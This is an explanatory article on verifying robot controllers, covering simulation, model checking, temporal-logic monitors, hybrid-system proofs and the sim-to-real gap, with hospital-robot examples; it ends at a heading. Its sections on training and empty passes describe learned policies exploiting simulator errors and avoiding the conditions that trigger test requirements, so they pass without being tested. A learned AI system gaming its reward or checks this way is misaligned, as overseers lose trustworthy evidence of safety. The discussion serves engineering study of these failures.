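# Checking robot behaviour with simulation, formal proof and field trials across the sim-to-real gap

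## The problem and the three ways of checking a robot

Robot verification and validation means judging, before a robot works among people, whether it will do what its makers and buyers want without hurting anyone. The three ways to do this are to prove theorems about a mathematical description of the robot, run its software in a simulated world, and observe the physical robot at work.

Moxi is a hospital delivery robot that carries lab samples, linens and medication and calls the lift for itself. Three work at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, and roughly two dozen other American hospitals also have them, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began rolling out a second version in August. The company's chief executive said the old version often had to move conservatively in hallways full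 of fast-moving people, doors and carts, and that the new one can move more confidently without being less safe. That may well be true, but a hospital would need evidence before believing it. A first month without incidents is some evidence, though a robot can easily go a month without meeting a child who darts out of a doorway.

### What there is to check

Most of what needs checking is software. The controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions, such as wheel speeds or joint positions. Engineers write many controllers by hand. A common type, the PID controller, compares a joint's position with its target and corrects it according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Other controllers are produced by reinforcement learning, in which a training program tries actions, scores the results and adjusts a neural network to raise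 the score. Roboticists call a learned controller a policy.

Walking robots nearly always learn in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move, because learning takes so much practice. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions before it walks stably. On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, with someone standing by to pick the robot up.

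To judge a controller, engineers also need requirements. A requirement states what the robot must do or must never do, precisely enough for an observer to tell whether any run met it. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, gives the example of a restaurant robot that must reach the kitchen and the customers' tables, must not crash into people and must never exceed 0.8 metres per second. In one test case, the robot starts in the kitchen with a map loaded and is ordered to Table 3. It passes if it avoids moving obstacles, keeps to the speed limit and stops within 0.3 metres of the table.

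That is a small scenario, which is a described situation with a setting, actors and events. The operating domain is much larger and covers the whole range of places, conditions and tasks the robot is approved for. For the restaurant robot, it might include a wet floor at closing time and a birthday party at Table 3.

Verification means checking that the robot meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements were the right ones. Suppose a hospital requires its robot to stop whenever anyone comes within two metres. The robot might obey on every run and still be a hazard, because it will also stop in the middle of the corridor when a resuscitation team comes running with a trolley. Comparing the robot with the written rule, whether by proof or by testing, can't expose this mistake. Somebody who knows hospitals has to look at the robot's behaviour and object.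 In their survey, Chur and colleagues assign that job to acceptance tests, in which users or customers confirm that the robot suits its purpose. Acceptance tests also start from written requirements, so whether they catch such mistakes depends a lot on how free the customers are to complain about things nobody wrote down.

### Realism against coverage

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) compared proof, simulation and experiment by their realism and by what they call coverability, which is how much of its model of the robot a method can examine. Methods with more of one generally have less of the other.

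Formal verification has the highest coverage of the three methods. An engineer first writes a formal model, a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. In model checking, the most common technique, the model is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For example, the robot could be waiting, moving or stopped, the corridor clear or blocked, and the lift door open or shut. This model has only twelve states, and a program can examine every possible path through them. If a path breaks the requirement, the program prints the sequence of states that led to the violation. If none does, the requirement holds for every run of the model, including runs nobody thought of. The model leaves out nearly everything physical, such as the polish of the floor and the weight of the robot.

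A simulator puts much of that back, including masses, wheels and laser beams, and it can run the robot's actual code. But each run tests only one case. If ten features of a scenario can each take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At a minute each, one computer would need about eighteen and a half years to run them all. More computers would shorten that time, but distance and walking speed vary continuously, so no number of runs can cover every value.

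In a field trial, the physical robot operates under real physics in the kind of place where it will eventually work. But trials are slow and expensive, and Webster and colleagues point out that human volunteers, safety assessments and costly equipment often severely limit how many times anyone can repeat a scenario. Nobody is allowed to stage some of the most informative scenarios, such as a patient collapsing in front of the robot, though a simulation can repeat them a thousand times.

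Requirements involve a similar trade-off. A logical formula has one exact meaning, but it is a poor way to express whether a nurse found the robot pleasant to work with. A volunteer in a trial can report that directly.

Advocates of formal methods have long objected that tests only sample a robot's possible behaviour. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark from 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argued that testing and simulation alone cannot supply enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. They are right about sampling, but a proof applies only to a model of the robot. Azaiez and colleagues concede that a changing environment makes it difficult to capture every interaction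 and uncertainty.

Errors in turning control equations into code may matter as much. Control theory usually treats time as continuous, but programs act in discrete steps, so the equations must be converted with care. In *Beyond the Control Equations*, Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) examined 184 controllers in open-source robot software and found that programmers often mapped the continuous equations directly into code and left the timing to the surrounding software. A guarantee that the equations are stable may not hold for such code, even if the physics in the model is perfect.

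### Where the simulator and the world differ

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator or model and how it behaves in the world. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) separate this difference from its cause by calling the mismatch between the simulated and real environments the "reality gap" and its effect on a particular policy the "performance gap". If J is the expected total score of a policy π, the performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. A policy that is robust to simulator errors can have a small performance gap even in a crude simulator, while a sensitive policy can fail because one detail is wrong. Success therefore doesn't require a perfect copy of the world, which would be impossible to build.

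Contact and friction are notoriously hard to simulate accurately. When a gripper closes on a medicine bottle, the surfaces deform, stick, slip and let go, and the friction changes with sliding speed. Simulators save time by treating bodies as if they touch at points and by simplifying the friction law, so a policy that grasps reliably in simulation may drop the real bottle. *ReDex* (2026), a study of robot hands, starts from policies trained in Isaac Sim, the simulation framework that Diligent also used in developing Moxi 2.0. On real hands, such policies have to cope with variation in surface friction and mass distribution, and with hardware wear, which can make a simulator that matched the robot inaccurate within months.

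Motors rarely do exactly what the software tells them, or do it at once. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a policy for a soft robotic fish with a single motor, and measured the motor properly only after the fish had swum. The real motor responded about 14 milliseconds late and could not turn faster than roughly 5 radians per second, whereas the simulated one had responded instantly and almost rigidly. The real motor's position gain, which sets how hard it pushes to correct a given error, was 5.41, compared with 800 in the simulator. The fish still came within 5 centimetres of an undisturbed target in 11 of 22 attempts. This large mismatch did not ruin the behaviour, though a 50% success rate would be too low for a robot delivering medication.

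Sensors and appearance cause a different sort of error, in which the robot misjudges what is in front of it. A simulated laser scanner traces ideal rays to ideal surfaces, but real returns depend on the material and the beam's angle, so a glass door or a steel trolley may look very different to a real scanner. Real depth cameras lose data in patterns, such as along the edges of objects. Many simulators instead add random noise of a fixed size, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy used to such noise may fail when the errors are correlated.

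Simulators also simplify people, usually modelling them as agents that follow preset paths and react to the robot in a few basic ways. A policy trained only with pedestrians who step aside may come to rely on this, but a porter pushing a bed backwards will not step aside. Better animation would not solve the problem, because it is often unclear how the robot should respond to a pedestrian.

### Why training makes the gap worse

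Learned policies are more vulnerable to simulator errors than hand-written controllers are. Training searches for the behaviour that scores highest in the simulator, and a behaviour can score highest because the simulator models it incorrectly. The same error may do no harm to a hand-written controller, because its designer worked from general principles and may not have relied on the faulty part of the simulator.

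The robotic fish shows how this happens. Its simulator computed thrust from the speed of the tail at each instant, v = 2πfA, where f is the frequency of the stroke and A its amplitude, with thrust proportional to v². Halving the amplitude and doubling the frequency left the thrust unchanged, so the simulator could not distinguish a broad sweep from a tiny, rapid flutter. A real fish gets its thrust from swirling water, which the model left out. When Maloney and colleagues let a policy command the motor directly, training converged on the flutter, at frequencies where nobody had validated the fluid model. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the policy could reach the permitted speed with an even smaller and faster stroke. They expected, with some reservations, that the flutter would fail in real water. So they made the policy choose the settings of a rhythm generator instead,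 and capped its frequency at the top of the range in which they had measured the fluid. This was the version that swam in the pool. A simulator has to be accurate only over the motions its controller can produce, and restricting the controller was easier than improving the fluid model.

Making a simulator more accurate on average is a less dependable fix. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot called ANYmal D by repeatedly predicting its next state from the network's own earlier predictions. He made 18 copies of a published version and trained each a little further on new data. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained inside 13 of them failed in a separate physics simulator. The study used no real robot, so the result concerns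 the gap between two simulators. Still, it is consistent with the fish example, since average accuracy helps little if training steers a policy towards situations the simulator predicts badly.

A learned policy's high score in the simulator it was trained in is weak evidence of how it will behave on a real robot, because training maximised that score, including any part that came from the simulator's errors. A simulator that someone else built with different simplifications provides a better test.

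### Two ways a pass can mislead

A robot can pass its checks and still fail in use, either because the model was wrong or because the robot met a situation that was never tested. Formal proofs mainly miss failures caused by a wrong model, since they cover every run of that model. Field trials mainly miss failures in untested situations, and simulation can miss both kinds.

Engineers can look for a wrong model, for example by running paired trials, in which the real and simulated robots start from matching conditions, and comparing the results. Untested situations are harder to find because a robot's possible inputs are effectively infinite. The missing cases may include the ones that would show that a policy is pursuing an unintended goal.

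### How developers test at present

Much of the public evidence about everyday practice is discouraging. Chur and colleagues examined 141 open-source repositories built on ROS, the most widely used software framework for robots. They found signs of simulation testing in 78 and no evidence of any testing in 51. Only one repository included predefined scenarios, which had the robot follow a circle, a figure of eight and a straight line. Most of the simulation testing seems to have consisted of someone watching the screen to see if the robot looked right. The researchers found no model checking and no monitors, which are programs that observe a run and report whether a requirement held.

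A firm that sells robots to hospitals presumably does more testing than the average open-source project, so these figures may not apply to it. They may also overstate testing, because a simulator configuration file was enough to count, or understate it, because trials on physical robots may leave no trace in a repository.

Published research on robot testing is also rather unsystematic. In the survey of 247 papers, test cases tended to come from usage scenarios and developers' experience, and field tests were often ad hoc. Only three papers dealt mainly with unit tests, which check small pieces of code individually. The research mainly covers testing the complete robot late in development, when it is hardest to tell which component caused a failure.

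There is a substantial literature on formal methods, but most of it is not about the machine-learning controllers now spreading fastest. Azaiez and colleagues reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024, of which 130 used model checking. Only 31 applied formal methods to a machine-learning component, though the number has been rising since 2018.

More careful developers move towards the real world in stages. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) describes a common sequence in which developers first simulate a model of the system for quick early development, then test the actual software in simulation, and then connect real hardware components. How much realism is worth the resources it takes remains an open question.

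The Swiss company ANYbotics already had a detailed simulation of its ANYmal D robot. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) added a program that searches for awkward arrangements of obstacles, which they describe in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*. The company's engineers used the program for six months on five versions of their navigation software. In a survey that eight of them completed, they reported that the program had uncovered deficiencies their hand-made tests had missed.

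## Writing down what the robot is meant to do

Suppose a ward manager wants a robot to bring a patient a cup without bumping anyone. Nobody could judge a run against that request, because it is unclear whether brushing a sleeve counts as a bump, whether the cup has arrived once it is on the bedside table or only when the patient is holding it, and whether a delivery after forty minutes still counts. Engineers have to settle these points with people who know the ward. They might agree that the cup must reach the patient's table and the robot must never touch a person.

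The next step is a formula. Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about how facts change during a run. Its building blocks are propositions, which are true or false at each moment, such as *delivered* or *contact*. Besides "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has operators for time. G p means that p always holds, F p that p holds at some point, and p U q that p holds until q does. The requirement becomes

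F delivered ∧ G ¬contact

One formula can contain another. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that, whenever it is at street 5, must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. They write this rule as G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). In this logic, "until" also requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually, which someone giving the order in English may not have meant.

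A program can then turn the formula into a monitor. One method, which Bacchiani (2026) uses in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, rewrites the formula after every step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Once the cup arrives, only G ¬contact remains. If the robot touches someone, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a failure. The run also fails if it ends with the cup undelivered.

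### Safety and liveness

"Never touch a person" is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad never happens. "The cup eventually arrives" is a liveness requirement, meaning that something good eventually happens. One moment of contact is enough to show that a robot broke the safety requirement, but no finite recording can show that it broke the liveness requirement, because the cup might still arrive later. In practice, engineers add a deadline or treat the end of the test as one.

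A robot that never moves satisfies the safety requirement never to drive into anyone. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that it would be just as easy to design a controller that ensures only liveness, meaning progress towards the goal, since it could drive there at full speed and ignore every obstacle. Ensuring both safety and liveness is the hard part. A developer who scores only safety will tend to end up with a robot that freezes in busy corridors.

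Liveness requirements also depend more on the surroundings. If a person may move freely, they can block the robot's path, wait for it to plan another and block that one too. The requirement must therefore state how much interference the robot has to cope with, for instance that someone may stand in the way for up to thirty seconds. Even a liveness proof may establish less than it seems to. For a robot approaching a waypoint on an empty straight lane, Mitsch and colleagues proved that at least one sequence of permitted choices takes it into the goal region and that no sequence overshoots. But the robot is also permitted to stay parked, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will arrive.

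### Scoring the margin

Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and clock times. Instead of a proposition for contact, an engineer can write d > 0.5, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, and attach a time window to each operator. G₍₀,₁₂₀₎(d > 0.5) means that the robot stays more than half a metre from people for the first 120 seconds. (If the bedside table is within half a metre of the patient, the robot can't both obey this and deliver the cup. Writing the two requirements side by side is a good way to notice.)

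The logic also gives each run a robustness score, which is the margin by which it passes or fails. For d > 0.5, the margin at any moment is d − 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its window and "eventually" the largest, while "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. Suppose the robot passes three people, at closest distances of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.62 metres. Then the score is

min(1.2 − 0.5, 0.9 − 0.5, 0.62 − 0.5) = min(0.7, 0.4, 0.12) = 0.12 m

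If it then passes a fourth person at 0.45 metres, the score drops to −0.05 and the run fails by five centimetres.

A robustness score is more informative than a pass alone. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes a hospital robot that must make timed deliveries to areas A and B while keeping out of C and D, where people may be working. Of six example paths, one enters D and fails. The other five pass, and only the score distinguishes a path that skirts D from one that stays well clear of it.

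The score has limitations. It depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that once comes within 0.62 metres of someone gets the same score as one that does so all day. If a formula combines a distance limit with a speed limit, the score is the smaller of a number in metres and a number in metres per second, a comparison that means little unless an engineer has put them on a common scale. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) notes that the recording must also be long enough to cover the formula's time windows.

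### Choosing what "safe" means

No robot can guarantee that it will never touch a person, because a person can walk into a parked robot. Someone therefore has to decide which collisions the robot is responsible for. Mitsch and colleagues define four notions of collision safety, and under each one the robot is responsible for a different set of collisions.

| Notion | What the robot must do | A collision it forbids | A collision it permits |
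|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Keep clear of every stationary obstacle | Driving into a parked bed | Driving into a walking nurse, since the notion assumes that nothing else moves |
| Passive safety | Keep clear of every obstacle while driving | Rolling into a nurse who crosses its path | Stopping dead in front of a porter, whose bed then hits it |
| Passive friendly safety | Meet passive safety, and leave moving obstacles room to brake when it stops | Stopping too close for the porter to brake in time | A porter who had room to brake but was looking at his phone |
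| Passive orientation safety | Keep clear, while driving, of obstacles it could see when it chose its path, and be able to stop within the area it could see | Swinging round into a bed just outside its field of view | Someone running up from behind and hitting the moving robot |

The last three also assume a known top speed V for obstacles. Passive friendly safety further assumes that people react within a time τ and brake at a rate of at least b. The stopped robot must then be more than V²/(2b) + τV away from them. If a porter pushes a bed at 1.5 metres per second, takes one second to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second, this distance is 1.125 + 1.5, or about 2.6 metres. In a crowded corridor the robot may find nowhere to stop that leaves this much room, which would make deliveries harder.

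Passive orientation safety is weaker than passive safety because it permits collisions with things the robot could not see. That seems reasonable in a traffic lane, where the driver behind is responsible for keeping their distance. It seems less reasonable in a hospital corridor, where people overtake on either side, because it lets designers leave out the rear sensors.

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) count more than avoiding collisions as safety. They include procedural safety (keeping steps in order and the task recoverable), operational safety (not carrying on alone when that has become unsafe) and semantic safety (not acting on hazardous or misunderstood instructions). They warn that unsafe behaviour can persist in runs that nominally succeed. For example, a robot might deliver tea on time and without touching anyone, but to a patient who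 must not drink before surgery.

### Errors in translation

A formula can be well-formed and still not mean what its author intended, and *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that the checking tool will apply it anyway. Even technical people often misread formulas. In a user study in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), twenty participants with scientific or technical backgrounds answered questions about formulas for a block-sorting robot. They were right 65.0% of the time with standard formulas and 86.3% with formulas broken into a hierarchy of smaller ones. These results exclude respondents who did badly, so the true figures are probably lower.

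Language models can now translate written requirements into logical formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and collected five attempts at each requirement from each model, 450 formulas in all. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened in 32 cases. In 23 cases, the formula could be true for a run that broke the requirement. These errors are worse because the monitor would report such a run as a pass.

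One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17% of first attempts at it were correct. The models tended to write the "if … then" the wrong way round. For example, suppose a hospital robot may enter the ward except during visiting hours. The mistaken formula would be G(¬visiting → may_enter). During visiting hours the "if" part is false, so the implication is true even if the robot enters the ward. The correct formula is a prohibition, G(in_ward → ¬visiting).

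Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the sentences. Schön and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opus 5.5 errors | GPT-6 Astra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover, with a fixed list of 36 propositions | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Instructions to visit places, move objects and take photos | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Nested sentences about five colours | 26.0% | 26.7% |

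The rover figures may overstate accuracy, since a language model paraphrased the commands and people at a mine may phrase things less tidily. Still, agreeing on the vocabulary in advance probably helps, and Newcomb and Ochoa suggest it too. Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that runs on a Raspberry Pi and can only produce well-formed formulas. It got 4.6% of the rover commands wrong, and a wrong formula is no easier to spot when it is well-formed.

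*ReasonSTL* (2026) explains that signal temporal logic is harder to translate into because the translator must also handle measured signals, physical units and thresholds. People often leave these details out. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for vague wording ("soon", or a speed with no number) and ambiguous wording, then asks the user about it before writing a formula. The system produced the right formula 67% and 71% of the time on two benchmarks, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system. On sampled signals, its formulas still gave the wrong verdict about one time in six. The people answering its questions had at least three years' experience with the logic, which few ward managers have.

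Clarifying questions don't remove every error, as one of the paper's examples shows. After two rounds of clarification, the requirement is that once a signal x₁ first exceeds 0.2, a signal x₂ must decrease by 0.5 for the next 30 seconds. The resulting formula is F₍₁₀,₁₅₀₎(x₁ > 0.2) → G₍₀,₃₀₎(x₂ < 0.5). This formula restricts x₂ during the first 30 seconds of the run, possibly before x₁ has exceeded 0.2, and it requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to drop by 0.5.

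*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) takes a statistical approach and lets the user set a maximum error rate for translations. The guarantee holds on average over instructions from one distribution, so it may not hold on a ward where people talk differently. A simpler precaution is to have someone who knows the job describe a few runs that should pass and a few that should fail, then check that the monitor judges them correctly. A single example run with the robot among the visitors would have exposed the visiting-hours mistake.

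### A sensor reading in place of a fact

Even a correct formula depends on its input, which on a real robot comes from sensors. An engineer might define *delivered* as "the gripper opened at the table", which is also true if the cup fell on the floor. The distance to the nearest person may actually be the distance to the nearest object the laser scanner detected. If the scanner misses someone's outstretched foot, the robot can run over it and still pass the check.

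Engineers can spot the mistake when the robot's log conflicts with evidence from outside its own sensors, such as ceiling camera footage or a reported injury. The comparison is easy in simulation because the simulator has the true positions. Engineers can evaluate the formula once on the true positions and once on the simulated sensor readings, then examine every run where the results differ.

If they know the size of the error, they can add a margin. Mitsch and colleagues let the robot's measured position differ from its true position by up to Δ, and add Δ to the distance it must keep. With an error of up to 0.15 metres, the robot in the example above would have to keep a measured distance of more than 0.65 metres. The run that scored 0.12 would no longer pass, since the real gap might have been only 0.47 metres. A margin doesn't help if the scanner never detects a person, so detection needs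 its own requirement.

### Empty passes

Many requirements have the form "if this happens, the robot must do that". If the condition never occurs, the run passes regardless of how the robot would have responded. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls such runs vacuous and considers them useless as tests. Passive safety, for example, requires a robot to be clear of obstacles if it is moving, so a run in which the robot stays parked passes vacuously.

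Learned policies can make the problem worse, because training may lead them away from the trigger. Bacchiani studied this in small grid worlds. In one, the robot had to reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever stepped on an activation square, visit a reset square afterwards. Two eight-move routes satisfied the formula, but only one touched the activation square. To tell them apart, he changed the formula so that the reset condition could never be met, then checked each route again. Only the route that avoided the activation square still passed, because it had never triggered the reset rule.

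He then trained 50 policies with a reward given only for satisfying the whole formula, and 44 of them left the reset rule untriggered more often than the average of comparable policies. Rewarding partial progress tended to have the opposite effect. In a taxi world, every policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, so the tests couldn't show whether any would make one. Avoiding such situations may be sensible, but a robot on a real ward can't always do so. These worlds were tiny and the proportions won't transfer to a hospital, though the mechanism could.

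A monitor can easily detect empty passes, where the condition that triggers a requirement never occurs, if it counts triggers as well as failures. Suppose a robot must stop when someone steps in front of it, and it passes all 1,000 runs, but someone stepped out in only 12. Only those 12 runs are evidence that the robot meets the requirement. The remedy, which Bacchiani also recommends, is to add scenarios that force the trigger.

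### Wishes that resist measurement

Some vague words can be replaced with a number, as when "soon" becomes "within two minutes". "Tactfully" is harder to define because the right distance depends on the situation. Half a metre may be polite with a stranger in the corridor but absurd with a patient reaching for the cup. Engineers can also limit speed, distance and sudden acceleration as proxies for comfort, but a robot can stay within those limits and still unnerve people who share a corridor with it.

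If the robot scores well but people are unhappy with it, the specification is probably missing something. Nurses may flatten themselves against the wall as it passes, for example, or someone may keep switching it off. Developers can reserve formulas for the minimum requirements that everyone agrees on, and have patients and staff rate a sample of runs to assess the rest. If the ratings don't rise with the measured margin, the margin is a poor proxy for comfort and developers shouldn't report it as comfort.

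It is even harder to check that a robot does what the user wanted, because it can pass every test while pursuing a different goal that happened to coincide with the right one in those tests. The ward manager who asked for the cup presumably wanted the patient to have a hot drink, but a cup of cold tea on a table beyond the patient's reach would meet the written requirement.

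## Proving that a hand-written controller avoids unsafe states

Formal proofs are easiest for hand-written controllers, because explicit rules are easier to inspect than software learned from data. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, therefore recommends writing a robot's high-level decisions as rules and keeping learned components for jobs whose rules nobody knows how to write, such as recognising objects.

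### Exploring every state of a toy robot

Suppose a robot at the end of a short corridor is either waiting or moving. The corridor is clear, has someone near its doorway, or is occupied, so there are six possible states. The robot must never move while the corridor is occupied.

The model also needs transitions, which are rules for what can follow each state. For example, a person must be near the corridor for at least one step before entering it. The programmer first tries the controller "move unless the corridor is occupied". The robot applies this rule to the present state, and its choice takes effect in the next one.

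A model checker starts from the initial state, lists every state that could come next, and does the same for each new state it finds. With this controller, it soon finds a violation:

1. The robot is waiting and the corridor is clear.
2. The robot is moving and someone is near.
3. The robot is moving and the corridor is occupied.

In the second state the corridor was not yet occupied, so the robot kept going just as the person stepped in. The model checker prints this sequence, called a counterexample, and the programmer can see what went wrong. The obvious repair is to let the robot move only if the corridor is clear. The transitions are then:

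| Present state | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Waiting or moving, corridor clear | Waiting or moving, with the corridor clear or someone near |
| Waiting or moving, someone near | Waiting, with the corridor clear, someone near or the corridor occupied |
| Waiting, corridor occupied | Waiting, with someone near or the corridor still occupied |

After one round of searching, the program has found the four states in which the corridor is not occupied. The second round adds "waiting, occupied" and the third adds nothing. The program has now followed every transition from every state the robot can reach without finding "moving, occupied", which proves that the robot never enters that state, however long it runs.

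The proof also depends on nobody getting from outside the doorway into the corridor within a single step. If a step lasts half a second, a running child could do it.

### Too many states, and some unlikely ones

Real robots need far more than six states. A battery gauge with ten levels would turn the six into sixty. If the robot has to track ten people, each in one of twenty places, there are 20¹⁰ arrangements of the people alone, or about ten trillion. Each added detail multiplies the number of states, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. Model checkers can save work by handling many similar states together, but engineers usually have to simplify the model as well, for instance by tracking only the nearest person. This takes skill, because a careless simplification can remove the detail that would have caused a failure. Luckcuck compares this skill to that of designing good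 tests or simulations.

Ordinary model checking also doesn't distinguish rare events from common ones. If the robot's sensor misses one in every hundred people who approach, a collision is possible and the requirement fails. This result isn't much help, because every real sensor misses something.

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each transition and computes how likely the bad state is. Say that at each step in a clear corridor, the robot has a 10% chance of finishing its delivery and a 5% chance of someone approaching. If it detects the person, it waits until they have gone. If it doesn't, assume that it hits them. The probability p of a collision during the delivery satisfies

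p = 0.85p + 0.05(0.99p + 0.01)

The first term covers steps in which nothing happens and the robot returns to its starting state. Solving the equation gives p = 0.0005/0.1005, or roughly one collision in 200 deliveries, which a hospital could compare with a limit. For a larger model, the program solves a similar equation for every state. The result is accurate only if the input probabilities are. If the sensor actually misses two people in a hundred, the risk almost doubles.

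### Discrete choices and continuous motion

Speed and distance vary continuously, so a robot's motion has no finite list of states to search. Engineers can model it as a hybrid system instead, in which a program makes discrete choices and physics runs continuously between them. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes hybrid systems as small programs that contain differential equations. A robot driving straight at a wall might look like this:

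((a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); drive)*

The symbol := sets a value, ∪ means "do either", ? marks a test that must succeed, and the star repeats everything any number of times. In each round, the robot either brakes at rate b or, if the test *safe* succeeds, accelerates at rate A. Then *drive* models the motion for at most e seconds, with the position changing at rate v and the speed at rate a, before the controller chooses again. Since the program leaves that choice open, a proof about it covers a controller that nearly always brakes as well as one that accelerates whenever *safe* succeeds.

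Requirements for such programs are written in differential dynamic logic. The formula [robot] P means that P is true after every run of the program *robot*, and ⟨robot⟩ P means that P is true after at least one. If d is the distance to the wall, the safety requirement is

(v = 0 ∧ d > 0) → [robot] d > 0

This formula covers infinitely many runs, so the proof usually relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the robot has room to brake, d > v²/(2b). It holds at the start because the robot is standing still some way from the wall. It also implies the requirement, because v²/(2b) is never negative.

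We must still show that one round preserves the invariant. If the robot brakes, d and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the spare room stays the same. If it accelerates, whether the invariant holds depends on the test *safe*.

### Deriving the safe distance

The controller may not get another turn for e seconds, so the test has to assume that the robot accelerates for all of that time. It covers ve + Ae²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Ae. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + Ae)²/2b. The robot may therefore accelerate only if

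d > ve + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/2b

For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with A = b = 1 m/s² and e = 0.1 seconds, the three terms are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.605 metres, which add up to 0.71 metres. If the wall is closer than that, the robot has to brake. With this test, the invariant still holds after either choice, which completes the proof for a straight line.

Platzer's theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks every step of such a proof. A mistake in its core code, which is fewer than 2,000 lines long, could let a false proof through, and it normally also relies on an outside program such as Mathematica for the arithmetic. People still have to supply some of the ideas. When Mitsch and colleagues used an earlier version, KeYmaera, for their proofs about ground robots, 85% of the steps were automatic, but they had to provide the invariants themselves.

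Attempting a proof is also a good way to find missing assumptions. One of Platzer's examples is the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The proof fails unless we assume that the ball starts at rest, because a ball thrown upwards would rise higher.

### Which obstacles and errors the proofs cover

Mitsch and colleagues went well beyond the straight-line case, with a robot that drives forwards in arcs across a flat floor. Its controller uses the well-known dynamic window algorithm, which rejects every combination of speed and turn from which the robot could not stop in time, then picks the remaining one that best serves the goal. They proved that all the remaining combinations are safe, so safety doesn't depend on how the controller picks among them.

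The robot never collides with stationary obstacles. For moving obstacles, the theorem guarantees passive safety, which means the robot will have stopped before anything hits it. These obstacles may turn or change speed at any time, including between the robot's decisions, as long as they stay below a known top speed V. There may be any number of them, each with its own top speed.

The robot must keep a larger distance from obstacles that might move. While it reacts and brakes, someone walking towards it can cover V(e + (v + Ae)/b). In the example above, reacting and braking take 1.2 seconds, so a porter walking at 1.5 m/s adds 1.8 metres and the safe distance grows from 0.71 to 2.51 metres. The restriction is more severe at doorways. Mitsch and colleagues calculated that a robot with A = b = 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds can pass 0.25 metres from a stationary door frame at 0.61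 m/s. If whatever is 0.25 metres away might move at 1 m/s, the limit drops to 0.12 m/s. The limit is zero for another robot that has stronger brakes but reacts more slowly, with obstacles that might move at 2 m/s, and hospital staff would probably find either robot very frustrating.

Some of this caution comes from simplifying the geometry. The first version of the test requires enough room in a straight line, whatever path the robot actually takes. A robot on a circular track 2 metres in circumference never gets more than about 0.64 metres from where it started, yet at 4 m/s with a one-second reaction time, the test would require 4 metres for the reaction alone. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a refined version, which measures the distance from the obstacle to the robot's arc, is also safe.

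The proofs also cover three kinds of error. The measured position may be wrong by a known amount, as in the previous section. The measured speed may also be wrong, in which case the controller uses the highest speed consistent with the reading. The proof for this case assumes that the robot can still detect when it has stopped. The motors and brakes may also deliver only a fraction of what the controller commands. The worst case is a robot that accelerates on good floor and then has to brake on a slippery patch, so the test leaves the acceleration A unchanged and reduces the braking b.

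All of these bounds are symbols, so one theorem covers every robot of this type, whatever its brakes and sensors. Somebody has to fill in the numbers for a particular robot, and the proof doesn't establish that those numbers are correct. If the top speed assumed for pedestrians is one that only 95% of them stay below, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

### Proving that the robot arrives

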